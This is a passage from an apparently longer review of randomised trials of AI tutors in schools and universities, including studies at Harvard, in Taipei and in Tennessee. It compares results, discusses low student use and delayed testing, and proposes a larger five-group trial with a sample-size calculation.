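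The grades may also differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Liu and colleagues randomised 30 instructors rather than 2,379 individual students, which makes chance differences between the groups much more likely. A few strict graders in the group with the assistant could lower its average. The instructors also knew whether their course had the assistant, which could affect grades if they did their own marking. The comparison within courses covers only 1,353 students. In the full sample, the estimated drop was 2.88 points and not statistically significant at the 5% level, according to Playtech. Students with access handed in about as much of their work as the others, and as punctually. The fall in participation is the firmer of the two findings because it was large in both samples.

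Of the 3,460 requests students made to the assistant, 73.8% sought a direct answer, explanation or solution, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on work the student had already done. On the bracket problem, a student seeking feedback would ask "Is my first line right?" rather than "What is x?" Tuning a tutor to respond well to mistakes can't do much for students who never show it their mistakes.

Low use is an old problem in educational software. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such products as directed. Adak and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low found that long-term access did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring conversations. Adak and colleagues coded that study as having no tutoring-specific training.

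Liu studied Arizona classes whose teachers assigned problems on Goblins, an AI maths tutor. About half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study wasn't randomised, so the pupils who used Goblins more may simply have been keener on maths. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found that access to an AI tutor in a marketing course made no significant difference, and that students who used the tutor more often did no better than those who used it less.

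### A physics lesson with an AI tutor

Students can hardly ignore an AI tutor when it delivers the whole lesson. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested such a tutor with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student took two lessons in consecutive weeks, one with the AI tutor and one in class, where students worked on problems in groups with an instructor's help. The class was a strong comparison because the instructors had refined it over many years.

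After the lessons, the median test score was 4.5 with the AI tutor and 3.5 in class. Students spent a median of 49 minutes on the AI lesson, compared with about 60 in class. Because every student took both kinds of lesson, differences in ability between students can't explain the gap.

The developers prompted the tutor and prepared much of its teaching in advance. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Kestin's team wrote instructions for each lesson. KQED reports that they told the tutor to encourage students to think and make an attempt before it revealed an answer. Students worked on the same activities as in class, and the tutor had the feedback notes Kestin had planned to use there.

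It is less clear how much of the gain came from the language model. Students with the tutor also worked alone and at their own pace, while a class has to move together. A printed worksheet with Kestin's notes might have produced part of the benefit, but the trial didn't test one. The trial also covered only two lessons and didn't test students again weeks later. Kestin thinks AI tutors should help students prepare for in-person teaching rather than replace it.

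### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also help by choosing what a student does next. Only one of the ten studies that measured learning was marked as using training specific to tutoring, and it took this approach. In that study, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), high school students in Taipei took a five-month course in Python programming. All had the same chatbot, which was prompted not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm picked each new problem's difficulty from four levels.

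The algorithm describes a student by three numbers: how well she performs at the start, how much she improves with each problem, and the highest level she could reach. It can't observe these directly, so it keeps many guesses and updates their probabilities as she works. To use invented numbers, suppose it gives her equal odds of being a fast or a slow learner. She then solves a problem in one serious attempt, which a fast learner would do 60% of the time and a slow one 20%. The chance that she is a fast learner rises from 50% to 0.6/(0.6+0.2), or 75%. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one that should leave her performing best, and gives her its first problem. It repeats the process after she solves it.

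Older systems of this kind mostly checked whether an answer was right. That works badly in programming, where almost everyone fails at first because of a missing bracket or colon. Chung and colleagues therefore had a language model estimate how many serious attempts a student had made and how good her conversation with the chatbot had been. Someone who asks what a variable represents is probably learning more than someone who types "Please tell me the answer."

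Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an in-person written exam without AI, which would move an average student to about the 56th percentile. External graders marked the exam, so the result doesn't depend on how strict each teacher was. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, because the researchers excluded those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or weren't in the standard programme. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups.

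The paper equates the gain to as much as six to nine months of schooling, a conversion that Chung told The Hechinger Report was "not a perfect estimate". It implies that reordering the problems in a five-month course added more learning than half a year of school does, which is hard to believe. The more modest result is still useful, since the adaptive sequence needed no extra teaching time. Chung and colleagues suggest that the sequence worked by keeping students engaged.

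The trial shows that reinforcement learning can improve a tutor without changing its replies. For the student with the bracket problem, whether she gets 2(x+5)=16 or a harder equation next may matter as much as the wording of a hint. Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

### A test one week later

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) is the only study on the top rung of the ladder. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle school pupils in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent a maths class on NUMI, a platform with videos, practice questions and worked solutions. Half also had an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers and guided them through mistakes. Adak and colleagues list no tuning for this tutor in their coding of the study.

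The researchers also randomly assigned each pupil a rule for moving on and one of two sets of topics to practise. Some pupils had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, a rule known as mastery, while others could move on after trying one. About a week later, everyone took a short test on both sets, so the researchers could compare each pupil's results on practised and unpractised material.

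In the first exercise, the mastery rule led pupils to attempt about 4.6 more questions but get only about 1.2 more right. The share who got three in a row right rose by 28.7 percentage points, but this alone produced no clear gain a week later. This matters to developers who use success during a conversation as a reward, because a pupil can answer three questions correctly and forget the method within days.

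The AI tutor slowed pupils down by about 1.6 minutes per question in the first exercise, but made them more likely to get their next answer right after a mistake. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the delayed question about the first exercise. They did no better on the matching question from the topics they hadn't practised, which suggests that the gain came from the practice itself. The three-point gain was roughly as large as the effect of practising at all.

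This is only weak evidence of lasting learning. The gain was marginally significant and appeared clearly only for the first exercise under the mastery rule. When researchers look at several exercises and groups, one marginal result can easily arise by chance. Repeating the trial with this comparison chosen in advance as the main one would test whether the gain is real.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A Socratic tutor that stepped in after each error and guided students back to the right answer improved learning on the skills they practised. Those students also spent nearly twice as long practising, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. AI explanations tailored to each student's errors were not detectably better than generic ones, and neither kind reliably beat just showing the correct answer. The study compared ways of using a language model,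 so it does not show whether tuning one would help.

### Why the results differ

The trials differ in so many ways that their results can't go on a single scale. (SD stands for standard deviations.)

| Trial | Language model | Compared with | When tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Tuned and prompted, with a teacher checking | Human tutors | Next unit | +5.5 points [−1.4 to +12.4] |
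| Liu and colleagues | Apparently only prompted | The same courses without it | End of term | −0.37 SD in grades |
| Kestin and colleagues | Prompted | An active class | After each lesson | 4.5 against 3.5 |
| Chung and colleagues | Prompted, plus trained choice of problems | The same chatbot with fixed problems | End of a five-month course | +0.15 SD |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | No tuning recorded | The same platform without AI | A week later | About +3 points on one practised question, under the mastery rule |

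In the more successful trials, what students would work on and when the tutor would help were decided in advance. At Maryland, students had to think of a reason to open the assistant. Such planning need not restrict access, though. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly gave an AI tutor to some of 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for good results. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own, which surprised the researchers. Adults with a reason to learn may not need the restrictions that protect 14-year-olds from copying.

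**Engagement.** Students can't learn from a tutor they don't use, and using one just to get answers may do harm, as it did with the unguarded chatbot in Turkey. Chung and colleagues' adaptive problems apparently helped by keeping students interested. But Ruffle&Riley showed that engagement alone isn't enough.

Kestin and colleagues compared a whole AI lesson with a whole class, which might help a university decide how to teach. Oreopoulos and colleagues compared a platform with and without its AI tutor, which better isolates the tutor's effect. The same tutor could look much better when compared with a written hint than with a good teacher, so a larger effect in one trial than in another doesn't show that its tutor was better.

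A test right after a lesson can't separate what a student has learned from what she briefly remembers. Among these trials, only the one by Oreopoulos and colleagues set a fixed delay between the lesson and the test. An end-of-course exam also covers older material, but students usually revise for it.

These four explanations fit the results, but they are mostly guesses made after the fact. The trials also differ in subject, length and the students' ages. Only a few features have been randomised within a single trial (the mastery rule in Tennessee, the choice of problems in Taipei and the reading requirement in Fischer and colleagues' study), and tuning is not one of them.

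### The missing experiment

To learn whether tuning a tutor helps students, researchers need to compare a tuned model with the same model before tuning. Nobody seems to have done this with real students and a delayed test. A good trial would also include a group without AI and vary the prompt, because a detailed prompt can improve a general model about as much as training does.

| Group | Language model | Prompt |
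|---|---|---|
| Plain | Original | Short |
| Prompted | Original | Detailed |
| Tuned | Tuned | Short |
| Tuned and prompted | Tuned | Detailed |
| No AI | None | None, but the same problems with written hints |

All students would practise the same problems in class for the same amount of time, and each would keep the same tutor throughout. All four tutors would have the same checked solutions. A teacher could watch the conversations and stop one for safety, but shouldn't rewrite the tutor's messages, or the trial would again measure the teacher and the model together.

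Students would take one test straight after the practice and another about three weeks later, both without help. If they had practised equations with brackets, the later test might include 2(x+5)=16, which uses the method they practised, and 3(x+2)=2x+10, which also has x on the right. Graders wouldn't know which tutor a student had used. Researchers would compare all students by the group they were assigned to, including those who barely used the tutor, because dropping them could leave only the keenest students.

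The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{d^2}$$

students. Here ρ is the correlation between their scores before and after, and a good pre-test reduces the number needed because it accounts for differences that already existed. If d is 0.15, as in the Taipei trial, and ρ is 0.7, each group needs about 360 students. If a quarter drop out, researchers should recruit about 480 per group, or 2,400 for all five. Most earlier studies were far smaller. In a review of experiments with ChatGPT that Chung and colleagues discuss, the typical group had about 36 students, and about 70% of the studies of learning lasted eight weeks or less.

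Low use would make the trial almost impossible. If only 15% of students used their tutor and the others gained nothing, an effect of 0.15 among users would average about 0.02 across all students. The trial would then need about 44 times as many students (1/0.15²). The practice therefore has to happen in class, as in Tennessee. Randomising individual students when they log in, as Oreopoulos and colleagues did, also avoids the problem of having only 30 instructors.

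Developers already have suitable pairs of models, such as LearnLM and Gemini 2.0 Flash, or EDUARDO-27B and the Qwen model it came from. If the tuned model beat the original only with the short prompt, tuning would mainly save schools from having to write a better prompt. If experts preferred the tuned model's conversations but students remembered no more three weeks later, the preferences used in training would be a poor guide to learning.

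The trial would also produce conversations labelled with what each student could do alone weeks later, which developers of tutors have lacked. Developers could check whether their reward models give higher scores to the conversations that led to better results, after allowing for what the students knew at the start. If they did not, further training with those reward models would be unlikely to help students learn algebra.
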